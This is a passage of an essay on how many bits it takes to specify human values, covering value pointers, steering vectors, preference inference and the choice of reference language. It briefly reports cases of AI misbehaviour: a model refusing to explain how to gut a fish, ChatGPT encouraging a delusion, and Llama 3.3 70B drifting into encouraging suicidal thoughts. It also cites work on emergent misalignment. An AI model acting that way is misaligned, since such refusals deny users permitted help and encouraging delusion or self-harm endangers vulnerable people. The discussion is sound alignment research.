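A short pointer helps only if it picks out V, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares doubt that it would. In "What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?", a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they grant that emergent misalignment is mildly good news, because it suggests that training a model to behave well in one area may improve its behaviour in others. But they doubt that the model's "goodness" direction matches real goodness. It might, for example, put too much weight on social consensus and too little on uncomfortable truths. They cite a model that refused to explain how to gut a fish because it classed the activity as unethical. They doubt the result would be good if a superintelligence pushed the world as far as it could in that direction.

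If W contains a near miss, V′, we can specify V by pointing to V′ and listing the corrections, as with the copy of the coin tosses that had ten wrong digits. K(V|W) stays small if V′ has a few isolated errors, but if V′ makes a great many unrelated errors in unfamiliar circumstances, the corrections could take up most of the description. The refusal about the fish shows that errors exist, but one example can't show how many there are or whether they have a common cause that a short correction would fix.

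Even if W contains only a near match for V, a "meta" solution such as coherent extrapolated volition may still be possible. K(V|W) would then be small if a short program could carry out such a solution using what W contains about how people reason and change their minds.

Steering experiments give some idea of how well single directions capture what people want from a model. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) attributes failures to cases where different examples of a behaviour suggest different directions, so that their average represents the behaviour poorly. People also want several qualities at once, such as helpfulness and trustworthiness. *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports that combining more vectors weakens the traits and makes the text less coherent, and that none of the methods it compares avoids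 this.

Lu and colleagues also propose a safeguard that keeps activations from falling below a threshold along their assistant direction. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that thresholds set using English don't transfer to other languages. These are failures of one kind of pointer, a constant vector with a fixed strength. A sentence or short program might succeed where a vector fails, so the results don't establish that K(V|W) is large.

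Training may also settle on a concept that the developers didn't intend because that concept is easier to reach. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* studies models trained on narrowly harmful data. It finds that a model can learn to misbehave only on the subject of the data, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution. Experts surveyed in advance had failed to predict that narrow training would have such broad effects. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how robust the phenomenon is, using a 14-billion-parameter model that goes through three successive rounds of training on financial advice. If the result holds, the pointer that is shortest and best fits the data may lead to a broader concept than the data illustrate.

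### Understanding a value and acting on it

The other main objection on the page from If Anyone Builds It is that the system might not act on the right concept even if W contains exactly that concept. For example, ChatGPT would say that people shouldn't encourage someone in a psychotic delusion, and then encourage a user in one. Yudkowsky and Soares think the machinery that selects which character a model plays is what matters, and that nobody knows how to build an AI that robustly pursues one chosen concept.

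Lu and colleagues found something similar on a smaller scale. In a conversation with a simulated user in distress, Llama 3.3 70B drifted away from the assistant end of the direction they had identified and eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping its activations within a normal range reduced the harm. They conclude that post-training only "loosely tethers" models to the assistant character.

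A participant in the exchange with Barnett used an analogy in which a scientist wants cells that will grow into meat in a vat, which would take about 500 specific genetic changes. If someone supplies a file that correctly scores any genome for this purpose, a computer program can specify the right genome very briefly by referring to the file. But the scientist still has no way to make the changes in a living cell, and cells don't make them by chance. The file shortens the description for a computer but not for the process that produces cells.

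Unlike the cells, language models have activations that developers can alter directly. The steering experiments changed what models did, not just what they could recognise. In ordinary conversations, then, getting a model to act on a concept seems to take few additional bits. It is much less clear whether this holds for the lasting goals of a more capable system, which is the case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares. Carlsmith guesses that the number of additional bits is extremely small there too, but he considers the reuse of concepts as motives even more uncertain than the size of the concepts.

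Even if specifying V takes few additional bits, those bits could be hard to find. A 50-bit lock combination is very short, but trying every combination at a million per second would take about 36 years. Training does better than blind guessing because it can improve a partly correct answer, but only where the training signal distinguishes V from similar concepts.

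## The view that there is no single target to measure

K(V) and K(V|W) are both lengths of a description of V, so neither has a value unless V is one definite thing. If "human values" could mean any of several functions, the number of bits depends on which function is meant. One reason to doubt that there is a single function is that what people want now may differ from what they would want after thinking it over.

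### Values that would survive reflection

In 2011 Wei Dai, a regular contributor to LessWrong, questioned whether evolution gives us any reason to think that our real values are complex. Evolution explains why people have many separate drives. But suppose someone's real values are the ones they would endorse in reflective equilibrium, after adjusting their intuitions and principles until these no longer conflict. Much of what looks like value might be mere behaviour that they would discard, and what remained could be simple.

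A reader asked whether Dai would give up boredom, or sympathy for other people. Dai thought it was possible. Dai gets bored, and sometimes wishes that didn't happen, but saw no clear reason to turn boredom into a preference about the future. A world without boredom seemed unattractive mostly because it looked too easy, and Dai suspected this reaction came from wanting to be seen as someone who likes a challenge. On this view, a drive doesn't become a value until the person has a reason to adopt it.

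The reader then suggested that an AI would need a lot of detail about people to fetch a cheeseburger without, for example, killing the neighbour's dog for meat, whatever people might conclude on reflection. Dai proposed a short rule that penalises any significant effect outside a certain area, except the cheeseburger's arrival. Dai also wanted more from V than safe errands, and thought V might be simpler than the instructions for running such errands.

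Some defenders relied on the antiprediction, the argument that the burden of proof falls on those who claim values are simple. Others replied that some values lead people to preserve them. Someone who wants to protect their family will also want to keep that desire, because losing it would put the family at risk. A critic answered that many beliefs also lead people to preserve them, and nobody thinks that is a good reason to hold them. This tendency might explain why a complex value would last through reflection, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to keep it.

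A more serious problem for both sides is that the result of reflection may depend on where a person starts. If people could modify their own minds without limit, someone who began by strengthening their safeguards against simpler values would end up with very different values from someone who began by weakening them. Dai agreed, and thought that ordinary thinking could have the same effect, because people differ in their intuitions about how to settle conflicts between intuitions. One person might end up with a principle of 500 bits and another with a billion bits of attachments, without either having made a mistake. Dai concluded that defenders of complexity may have to retreat to the weaker claim that people with simple values have plans that would be bad by the defenders' own values.

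Even someone who becomes a utilitarian through reflection has many choices left. They must decide whether two identical copies of a happy mind count twice, whether to maximise total or average welfare, and how to compare infinite worlds. They also need a definition of pleasure that determines whether a program becomes ten times happier when it stores a number ten times larger. Any of these choices can change which future is best. A defender of the view that human values are complex added that utilitarians had produced no theory precise enough to code in 60 years. Dai replied that until recently they had little motive to try, and that if every precise ethical theory is complex, human values needn't be much more complex than a pleasure maximiser's.

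The free choices in a theory such as utilitarianism can take few bits to record. Twenty choices with ten options each take about 66 bits, if each option can be stated briefly. But those choices allow 10^20 versions of utilitarianism, all of roughly the same length, so people could agree closely on the number of bits needed to specify human values while disagreeing completely about what those values are.

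### Many motives for the same behaviour

Another approach is to infer V from what people do, ignoring what they would conclude on reflection. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, represent a person's behaviour as a policy, π, which gives the person's action in every situation. They split the policy into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality, biases and mistakes. A pair (p, R) fits the person if p(R) = π.

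For example, suppose someone chooses between fruit and cake twice a day, and always takes fruit at noon and cake at night. At least five pairs fit this behaviour:

| Reward function | Planner | What a helper who maximised the reward would serve |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Takes the higher score | Fruit at noon, cake at night |
| −1 for whatever the person does, 0 otherwise | Takes the lower score | Cake at noon, fruit at night |
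| 0 for everything | Takes fruit at noon and cake at night, whatever the scores | Anything |
| 1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Takes the higher score at noon, but the sweeter food when tired at night | Fruit both times |
| −1 for fruit, 0 for cake | Takes the lower score at noon, but the sweeter food when tired at night | Cake both times |

Most people would probably choose the fourth row, in which the person wants to eat well and gives in at night. Watching more meals wouldn't help, because every row predicts the same meals, even though the helper's instructions cover every possible menu. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the problem is general. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that policy from that reward function. An AI that knows the policy perfectly could still choose a course of action whose loss, by the person's true reward function, is at least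 half the worst possible loss.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that Occam's razor, which usually helps when many hypotheses fit the data, doesn't help here if simplicity is measured by Kolmogorov complexity. You can recover π from any pair that fits by applying the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for π. The pairs in the first three rows come close to that minimum because, given a program for π, defining "1 for whatever π does" or "do π whatever the scores" takes only a few more instructions. These pairs are degenerate, meaning they fit the behaviour without explaining it.

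Reversing both the reward function and the planner also takes only a few instructions, as in the step from the fourth row to the fifth. So every sensible account of a person has a counterpart of almost the same length in which the person has the opposite values. Both results assume a reference language in which these instructions are short.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify how large each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias. Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some subjects changed their minds about which of two choices was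 rational after hearing an argument. If the conjecture is right, V contains information that isn't in π, so even perfect knowledge of behaviour wouldn't supply it. That information would have to come from what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, such as that paying more because of a social security number is a mistake but paying more for better chocolate isn't.

### Whether Occam's razor might suffice

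A critic on LessWrong replied that this argument would also undermine physics. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions. A degenerate alternative starts with a void and has a single law, that exactly those events happen. This alternative is barely longer than the shortest description of the events, yet few people conclude that Occam's razor can't find the laws of physics.

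The critic also found a gap in the case for the conjecture. The degenerate pairs contain a program for π, and the shortest such program might work by computing p(R) for the sensible planner and reward function. In that case, the sensible pair would be slightly shorter than the degenerate pairs built from it. The sensible pair may be very complex, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but the conjecture depends on whether it is more complex than π.

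Armstrong answered that a physicist who could predict everything, including what would have happened in other circumstances, would be finished, but someone who could predict everything a person does would still have to separate the person's aims from their errors. He added that the sensible pair also has to generate a complicated account of those errors, so it is longer than π unless some simple method can extract the account from π. The critic said that this assumed what Armstrong was trying to prove. Armstrong accepted that such a method might exist, but took the failure to find one as evidence that it does not.

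The critic's point about the gap seems right, so nobody has shown that the sensible pair is longer. But the point rules out the reversed pair less easily. Suppose the reversal adds ten bits. A learner that halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit would favour the original by about 1,000 to 1. But those odds depend on ten bits out of perhaps millions, and in a language where the reversed version was slightly shorter, the learner would favour that version instead.

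Another commenter suggested using what people say about themselves, for example that they would exercise instead of watching television if they were more rational. That seems to rule out the degenerate pairs. Armstrong replied that speaking is also behaviour, so the learner needs an assumption about when people are sincere and correct. We constantly make such assumptions, and Armstrong and Mindermann think people must share many of them, since we often agree about one another's mistakes.

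The critic had a different reason to doubt that Occam's razor was sufficient. A mature theory of the brain probably wouldn't divide it into a planner and a reward function. It might instead describe many components, and people would have to debate which ones an AI should serve and which it should improve on. If so, V depends partly on the outcome of that debate.

### Harmless differences and differences that matter

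Some differences between reward functions don't matter. Adding 10 to every score, or doubling every score, leaves every comparison unchanged, including comparisons between gambles, because their average scores change in the same way. Functions related like this express the same values, so we can define N as the length of the shortest one.

Multiplying every score by −1 is just as easy to write, but it makes the best outcome the worst. Description length is therefore a poor guide to whether two candidates for V are nearly the same. N and V can also be uncertain to different degrees. If the only question were whether V was a certain function or its reverse, we would know N to within a few bits but not know what to build. Dai's question about reflection leaves N uncertain as well, because a single principle and a full catalogue of drives could have very different lengths.

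### Values that don't form a single ranking

Each candidate so far has been a function that gives every outcome a number. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that human values have this form. They describe someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. The person may prefer neither option without considering them equally good. If the options were equally good, adding a hundred dollars to one would decide the choice, but here it probably wouldn't.

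Numbers can't represent such a gap, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences, and conclude that utility functions, which score outcomes by how much a person prefers them, are at best approximate. The usual way of collecting data hides this problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) points out that developers generally make people choose between two answers and don't let them call the answers incomparable. A fully rational person can then appear to make mistakes.

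Incomplete preferences can still have a description length. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention several ways to represent them, such as scoring freedom and security separately. One option then beats another only if it does at least as well on both scores and better on one. A program can compute this comparison, so it has a K. A complete ranking, however, has to fill the gaps that a person's preferences leave open. If there are 1,000 gaps and each could be filled either way, 2^1000 complete rankings agree with everything the person prefers. Picking one arbitrarily would take up to 1,000 bits, none of which describe the person. A rule such as "freedom comes first" might fill all the gaps with only a few bits, but the person doesn't hold that rule either.

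Another objection is that preferences may not exist until people need them. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think people construct preferences from reasons and from concepts such as health, beauty and helpfulness. In the model they propose, a person first evaluates the options by each concept separately, then weighs the evaluations against each other where possible, and finally decides. The weighing depends on the context, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. You could still write a program for the whole process, but it would output a different ranking in each context, so anyone who wanted a single V would have to say which contexts count.

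People also differ. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticises current training methods for treating people's preferences as uniform and unchanging. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't think that combining everyone's preferences is the right goal. They would have each AI system follow standards that the people affected have negotiated for its role, such as those of a good assistant. There would then be many targets, each with its own description length, and some would not exist until people had agreed on them.

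### Choosing a utility function by its simplicity

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy argues that the objection that humans have no utility function is confused, because asking whether an AI is safe or good already assumes that we have more or less well-defined values. She compares these values to the sun's centre of mass, which astronomers use even though it is not perfectly well defined, since nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun. The comparison works if all reasonable definitions give nearly the same answer, but the fruit and cake example shows that reasonable-looking ways of inferring values from behaviour may not.

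Kosoy also has a proposal for choosing among the candidates. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, give her measure of how far a policy π pursues a goal as

g(π) = max over u and M of [ min K(π′) − K(u, M) ]

Here u is a utility function, and M is a universal machine that fixes the agent's prior beliefs. The minimum is over every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as the person's policy π, judged by u and those beliefs. The score for each u is therefore the length of the shortest such policy minus the length of u and M. A high score means that a short goal accounts for behaviour that would otherwise take a long program. The utility functions with the highest scores are the natural candidates for the person's own.

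For example, ignore M and suppose π takes 6,000 bits. Let u be a 200-bit function that measures pleasure, and suppose the shortest policy that produces as much pleasure as π takes 900 bits. Then u scores 900 − 200 = 700. The function that rewards doing exactly what π does takes about 6,000 bits, and so does the shortest policy that satisfies it, so it scores about 0. A function that assigns 0 to everything also scores about 0, because every policy satisfies it equally well. The reverse of u scores below 0, because a very short policy that does nothing would probably produce less pleasure than π.

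The degenerate candidates therefore lose, and Kosoy considers the proposal an answer to Armstrong and Mindermann. But to rule out the reversed values, it relies on the plausible normative assumption that people try to get what they want, with some success.

Using this definition to find out how complex V is would be partly circular, because it counts complexity against each candidate. Suppose a richer function, with separate terms for friendship, freedom and so on, takes 5,000 bits, and the shortest policy that serves it as well as π does takes 5,600. Its score is the difference, 600, which is lower than pleasure's. If each bit of the utility function counted half as much, the richer function would win by 3,100 to 800. Xu and Rivera describe a related method with an adjustable constant that sets the penalty for length. The choice of constant could decide the dispute between people who think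 V is simple and people who think it is complex.

The circularity is less of a problem when the selected function is long. If a rule that favours short functions still selected a very long one, that would be good evidence that nothing short explains human behaviour well. If it selected a short one, the rule's penalty on length might be the reason. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) measure how far a system pursues a utility function, or one of a class of functions, that the analyst supplies. This method can test a proposed V, but the proposal has to come from somewhere else.

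It is also unclear whether Kosoy's definition selects a single function. She says there is no canonical way to ascribe a utility function to a rock, and expects a stable answer only for policies with very high scores. She conjectured that if an ideal agent is optimal for two utility functions, the two must be equivalent in a certain local sense. A later note on the page says the conjecture is false as stated, though other versions may be true.

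High scores may be hard to get. A commenter pointed out that a program can pursue u very effectively by searching through possible plans, and that it may need only a few instructions beyond u itself to do so. If the search adds 150 bits in the example, a 350-bit policy serves pleasure at least as well as the person does, and the score falls from 700 to 150. This would seem to limit every candidate's score, however purposeful the person is. But such a search could take longer than the age of the universe, and Kosoy agrees that a realistic version of the measure would have to count computing time.

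Humans might score low even then. The LessWrong post *Adaptation Executors and the Telos Margin* proposes a similar measure, the complexity of an agent's behaviour minus that of the simplest utility function matching it. Its author doubts that any utility function expresses human decisions much more briefly than a list of the adaptations that produce them. A commenter on another post, *agency is not a natural kind*, thinks such a function would be at least as complex as the human genome, and would not strictly be a utility function because some preferences would be inconsistent or missing. If they are right, many candidate utility functions could have almost the same low score but differ in length by thousands of bits or more.

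## How much the choice of reference language changes the number

The invariance theorem limits how much K(V) can differ between two languages. It dates from the 1960s, and its proof takes only a few lines.

### The invariance theorem

Take two general-purpose languages, and write K₁(x) and K₂(x) for the lengths of the shortest programs that print x in the first and in the second. In the first language, you can write an interpreter for the second, which is a program that reads any program in the second language and carries it out. Suppose this interpreter is c₁ bits long. If you put it in front of the shortest program for x in the second language, the two together make a program in the first language that prints x. The shortest program in the first language can't be longer than that, so

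K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + c₁

An interpreter of c₂ bits in the other direction gives K₂(x) ≤ K₁(x) + c₂. If c is the larger of c₁ and c₂, then for every x

|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ c

The smallest c that works for every x is the invariance constant of the two languages. It doesn't depend on x, because the same interpreter handles every program. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "native" to Computer Science?*, describe the constant as the length of an interpreter written in a language such as Lisp. If a Python interpreter written in Lisp took 50,000 bits and a Lisp interpreter written in Python took 20,000, the lengths of any object's shortest programs in the two languages would differ by at most 50,000 bits.

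The theorem requires that lengths be measured in bits and that the language accept an interpreter followed by an unaltered program. Lengths must be in bits because a larger alphabet trivially shortens programs. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff point out that squaring the number of symbols halves every length. To illustrate the second condition, Bédard mentions a machine that can run any program, but only if the program is written as a tally, so a 20-bit program becomes a row of more than a million 1s. No constant bounds the difference in program length between that machine and an ordinary one.

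### One fixed object

Bédard considers the choice of machine irrelevant because the constant c doesn't matter for sufficiently long strings. If c is 50,000 bits, it is 5% of a million-bit string and 0.005% of a billion-bit string. This is a good reason to ignore c when proving theorems about ever longer strings.

But V is a single object and doesn't get longer. If K(V) is a billion bits in Lisp, a constant of 50,000 hardly affects it. If K(V) is 8,000 bits in Lisp, the theorem allows any length in Python from one bit to 58,000 bits.

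The constant also depends on which two languages you compare, and no single constant covers all pairs. The constant for a given pair holds for every object, but for any given object you can find a language that makes its description as short as you like.

In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information* (1968, a translation of his 1965 paper), Kolmogorov says he designed the theorem for amounts of information so large that the constant is negligible. He thought it meaningless to ask how much information the sequence 0110 conveys about the sequence 1100. Romano, Sigman and Figueira (*LT²C²*, 2013) likewise call the choice of machine a fundamental problem for short sequences.

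### A machine with the answer inside

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, shows how large the effect can be. He starts with an ordinary universal machine, U, and a string of a million coin tosses, which almost certainly has no short program on U. He then defines a second machine that has the string built in. If we use V in place of his string, the rigged machine, R, works like this:

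- On the input 0, it prints V.
- On an input that starts with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest on U.
- On any other input, it prints nothing.

R is universal, because it can compute anything U can. V now takes one bit to specify, and everything else takes at most one bit more than before.

The invariance theorem still holds for U and R, but the constant between them is about as large as K(V) on U. It can't be much smaller, because the shortest program for V is K(V) bits long on U and 1 bit long on R. It doesn't need to be much larger, because U can imitate R using a program for V and a few extra instructions. The information in V has moved from the program into the machine. Delahaye and Zenil (2008), in *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity*, describe complexity "buried" in a machine in this way.

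Someone could do the same for many goals at once. A machine with 1,000 goals built in can give each of them an 11-bit program, with one bit to indicate that the goal is built in and ten to identify which one it is. Programs for everything else become only one bit longer.

Programmers often do something similar to R when they use a software library. If a Python library contained a function for V, a program could call it in a few characters. A world model can also serve as a library. If a machine has an 8-gigabyte language model W built in, the length of V on that machine is about K(V|W), and the constant between that machine and U could be as large as 6.4 × 10^10 bits. So people who think N is large and people who think it is small for a knowledgeable reader disagree partly about the reference language. The invariance theorem can't settle that disagreement, because it applies equally to both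 machines.

### Comparisons between goals

Comparative claims, such as that V is more complex than the goal of making paperclips, are more sensitive to the choice of language than claims about a single goal. A change of language can shorten the description of one goal and lengthen that of the other, so if each length can change by up to c, the gap between them can change by up to 2c.

Suppose V takes 8,000 bits in one language and the paperclip goal takes 1,000. If c is 4,000, a second language could give V 4,000 bits and the paperclip goal 5,000. The gap between them would shift by 8,000 bits, making V the simpler goal. Delahaye and Zenil point out more generally that for two strings of different complexity, one can construct a universal machine that reverses their order.

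A small change to R shows that a gap can move by almost the full 2c. The new machine still prints V on the input 0, but it requires 8,000 ones in front of every other program. V then takes 1 bit to specify and the paperclip goal takes 9,000. The constant c between this machine and U is 8,000, so 2c is 16,000, and the gap has moved by 15,999.

### Kolmogorov's defence

Someone would choose R as a reference language only if they already wanted V to be short. Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could single out one language "without explicit arbitrariness", but he expected "reasonable" choices to give similar estimates that would "converge on hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". The complexity of *War and Peace* would then be almost uniquely defined.

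A few hundred bits would be a small error for *War and Peace*. Kolmogorov reports tests at Moscow State University in which people who already knew the language and style guessed how literary texts continued. The tests gave upper estimates of 0.9 to 1.4 bits per character. The novel has roughly three million characters, so describing it to such a reader would take at most about 2.7 to 4.2 million bits. A 300-bit difference between reference languages is about one ten-thousandth of that, and much smaller than the difference between the two estimates.

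He offered no proof that reasonable languages agree this closely, and some popular languages may not. The standard Python interpreter contains several hundred thousand lines of C code. At 40 characters a line and 8 bits a character, 300,000 lines is 96 million bits. The shortest possible interpreter must be far smaller, because much of that code makes Python fast or provides extra functions, but it would have to be hundreds of thousands of times smaller to fit in a few hundred bits.

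If Kolmogorov was right and reasonable languages differ by 300 bits, V in Arbital's example of a 1,000-byte specification would take between 7,700 and 8,300 bits instead of exactly 8,000. An error of less than 4% wouldn't affect the claim that V is too long to guess. A 300-bit difference would matter more for the 400 bits that the labelled data leave open in the same example, because a change of that size in N alone could make the remainder anything from 100 to 700 bits.

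The choice of language matters proportionally much more for the 50-bit pointer, which is Carlsmith's estimate for a concept that a model already has. The invariance theorem also holds for conditional complexity, with the same kind of constant, so reasonable languages could give the pointer any length up to 350 bits. That would still be tiny compared with a K(V) of a billion bits, and the claim that K(V|W) is small doesn't require a more precise figure.

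In the imaginary database of concepts, the pointer to pleasure takes about 4 bits and the pointer to wabi-sabi about 17. That 13-bit gap is far smaller than the difference Kolmogorov allowed between reference languages, so a change of language could reverse which pointer is shorter. Anyone who argues that training favours the goal with the shorter pointer therefore has to specify a language and explain why training would use the same one.

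Kosoy's measure of goal-directedness has a similar problem. Each candidate's score is one length minus another, so a change of language can move a score by up to 2c and the gap between two scores by up to 4c. If pleasure scores 700 and a richer utility function scores 600, a change of language could produce a tie even if c is only 25 bits.

### Looking for a natural machine

Kolmogorov's defence would be stronger if we could mathematically distinguish reasonable machines from rigged ones. Müller noticed that R can simulate U with one extra bit, whereas U needs a full description of V to simulate R. Perhaps unnatural machines are the ones that are hard to simulate on other machines.

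To make this precise, he imagines feeding random bits to a universal machine. After each bit, the machine handles the remaining input as a possibly different machine would. For example, once R has read a 1, it behaves exactly like U. The process therefore moves randomly from one machine to another, skipping any that aren't universal. If it eventually spent a fixed share of its time at each machine, wherever it started, these shares would be natural weights. Rigged machines would get little weight, and averaging over all machines would give a measure of complexity that didn't depend on choosing one.

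Müller proves that no such shares exist. He constructs an endless series of universal machines, M₁, M₂, M₃, …. The machine Mᵢ reads i random bits, becomes an ordinary machine if they are all 0, and otherwise becomes the next machine in the series. The chance of moving to the next machine is 1/2 for M₁, 3/4 for M₂ and 7/8 for M₃. The product of all these chances is about 0.29, so a process that starts at M₁ has about a 29% chance of following the series forever and never returning. In the long run, the share of time spent at any given machine falls to zero.

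Natural weights exist for some restricted sets of machines. In Müller's example, every machine in the set has the same reset word and behaves like the same universal machine after reading it. But someone has to choose the word and the universal machine, and different choices lead to different weights.

He also gives a more general reason to expect failure. If V and the paperclip goal are written as strings, we can define a machine S that runs programs as U does, except that it prints V whenever U would print the paperclip goal, and vice versa. V then takes exactly as many bits on S as the paperclip goal takes on U. U needs information about both goals to imitate S, as we might expect if S is unnatural, but S needs exactly the same number of bits to imitate U. So we can't use the test that exposed R to tell which of U and S is the natural one.

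Müller interprets such swaps as renaming the objects that strings describe. A physicist recording the state of a gas can list positions before or after velocities, and the two records may differ in complexity although the gas is the same. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. His argument is convincing for any test based only on how machines simulate each other. One could still prefer U to S on other grounds, such as being easier to build, but those grounds would need their own defence.

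### Measuring agreement

If you run many small programs, strings with short descriptions should appear more often than others. Delahaye and Zenil ran all 4,096 Turing machines with two states and two symbols, and the 256 simplest cellular automata, which repeatedly update a row of cells according to each cell's neighbours. They counted how often each kind of machine produced each short string. Of the three-digit strings the Turing machines produced, 87% were 000 or 111.

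Delahaye and Zenil then compared the two rankings, after grouping each string with its mirror image and with the string made by flipping every digit. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation was 1 for strings of two or three digits, fell to 0.44 for six digits, and was about 0.8 for 9 to 12 digits. They conjecture that the two rankings converge as the strings get longer, and propose calling a machine "natural" if it preserves the common order.

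This is some evidence that independently designed machines rank strings similarly by simplicity. But the strings had at most 12 digits, and no comparison involved more than 15 groups. Two machines can also rank strings in the same order while giving them different numbers of bits. The researchers say that some other models of computation clearly don't preserve the order, so the definition of "natural" depends on which machines they started with.

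Human psychology could provide another standard. Romano and colleagues designed a language whose basic operations are ones people can do in their heads, such as printing a digit and repeating a pattern. In this language, an alternating sequence has a short description but the digits of π don't. The researchers asked people to produce random sequences, then adjusted the language to fit the patterns in each person's sequences. The adjusted version predicted that person's later sequences better than an average version did.

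The length of V in a language like this could vary from person to person, even though the language might seem suitable for describing what people value. The language is also deliberately too weak to run every program, so the invariance theorem works in only one direction. V can't be much longer in Python than in this language, but it could be shorter by any amount.

### Predictors and agents

Some uses of Kolmogorov complexity can tolerate a poor choice of machine. Solomonoff's prediction method gives more weight to hypotheses with shorter programs, then discards those that the data rule out. Different machines give different weights, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) notes a standard reply that the predictions converge as data accumulate. For a sequence that follows a fixed computable rule, changing the machine changes the upper limit on total mistakes only by a constant.

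In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) shows that agents have no such protection. He studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that weights possible environments by the length of their programs and takes the actions with the highest expected reward. For any computable policy that keeps earning at least some minimum reward, he constructs a universal machine that makes AIXI follow it. The machine gives a lot of weight to environments in which any departure from the policy permanently ends all reward. AIXI therefore never departs from the policy, and never learns that this penalty doesn't exist. In one example, the agent earns a reward for each binary digit it predicts correctly. The machine can make it stick to a policy that gets only a third of the digits right, although tossing a coin would get half right.

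A machine that does this needn't be very different from an ordinary one. If the agent would explore only when it expected less than a thousandth of the maximum reward, the rigged machine needs 10 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. The number the ordinary machine needs to run the rigged machine's programs depends mainly on the length of the policy's description, which could also be short. So a difference within Kolmogorov's allowance might determine everything the agent does. Similarly, if a learner is choosing between two goals that both fit all the training data it will ever get, the data can't correct a bad choice of language.

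Leike calls Müller's attempt to find natural machines "remarkable but unsuccessful". He also considers accepting only machines that have short interpreters to and from some reference machine. That would exclude R if the reference machine were U, but he points out that someone still has to choose the reference machine.

### Simplicity realism

Carlsmith suspects that many discussions in computer science assume what he calls "simplicity realism", the view that simplicity is objective and that different languages all measure it, though imperfectly. He doesn't want to assume simplicity realism, and thinks that without that assumption writers need to say which kind of simplicity they mean. He is also unsure when the constants between languages matter, including in his own analysis of schemers.

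He grants that different measures often give similar results, which is probably the best reply to his doubts. In every common programming language, a short program can print a million alternating digits, but printing the results of a million coin tosses takes a long one. The rankings from Turing machines and cellular automata also agreed fairly well, although nobody designed either kind of machine to match the other. This much agreement would be surprising if simplicity depended entirely on the language.

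Carlsmith adds that the agreement could have many explanations. For example, people with similar brains designed all these languages for similar purposes, often borrowing ideas from earlier ones. The languages could therefore have the same biases even if there were no objective simplicity to measure.

N may be well defined as long as languages agree closely enough, whatever the reason. But the evidence that they agree comes from patterns such as repetition, which all these languages can express in a few steps. None of them has friendship or fairness as a basic operation. English has words for both, and a language model can now carry out instructions in English, so English is a reasonable language for describing what people value. An interpreter for English would have to contain much of what people know about the world, so the constant between Python and English is probably much closer to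 the size of W than to a few hundred bits.

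## What can be known about a quantity that cannot be computed

Suppose everyone agreed on a reference language, and some program in it computes V. The shortest such program has a definite length, a whole number of bits. K is uncomputable, meaning no general method finds the length of the shortest program for every object, but that length still exists. Similarly, an exact number of people were alive at noon on 1 January 1500, although nobody can find out what it was.

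V might also have no program at all. A person might prefer futures in which a computer program eventually stops to futures in which it runs forever, whatever the program is. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can always tell these two cases apart, so no program could rank every future as this person does. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff assign infinite complexity to an object that no program outputs. This possibility probably doesn't matter in practice, because any finite list of verdicts has a program that prints it.

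### Berry's paradox

We can't reliably find K(x) by running every program in order of length until one prints x, because some programs run forever and no general test distinguishes them from programs that are merely slow. A 500-bit program that is still running after a year might print x the next day.

The proof that no cleverer method exists comes from a paradox that Bertrand Russell published in 1908 and credited to G. G. Berry, an Oxford librarian. It concerns "the smallest integer not definable in less than eleven words". That phrase has ten words, so it seems to define an integer that no phrase of its length can define. If we replace definitions with programs, the paradox becomes a proof:

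1. Suppose a program C computes K(x) for every string x, and suppose C is 100,000 bits long.
2. Write a second program that goes through all strings, starting with the shortest, and uses C to find the complexity of each. It prints the first string whose complexity is more than a million bits. Such a string must exist, because there are infinitely many strings but only finitely many programs of a million bits or fewer.
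3. The second program consists of C, the number one million (which takes 20 bits) and some instructions for the search. It might be 101,000 bits long in total.
4. This 101,000-bit program prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction, so C doesn't exist.

A longer C would still lead to the contradiction, because raising the threshold from a million to a billion adds only 10 bits to the second program.

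The same argument also limits methods that only compute a lower bound on each string's complexity. Shen (2015) proves in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that the bounds from any such method stay below some fixed ceiling, however complex the strings are.

This doesn't prevent us from knowing the complexity of one particular object. If K(V) happens to be 8,000, a program that prints "8,000" gives the right answer, but the difficulty is showing that it's right.

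### Upper and lower bounds

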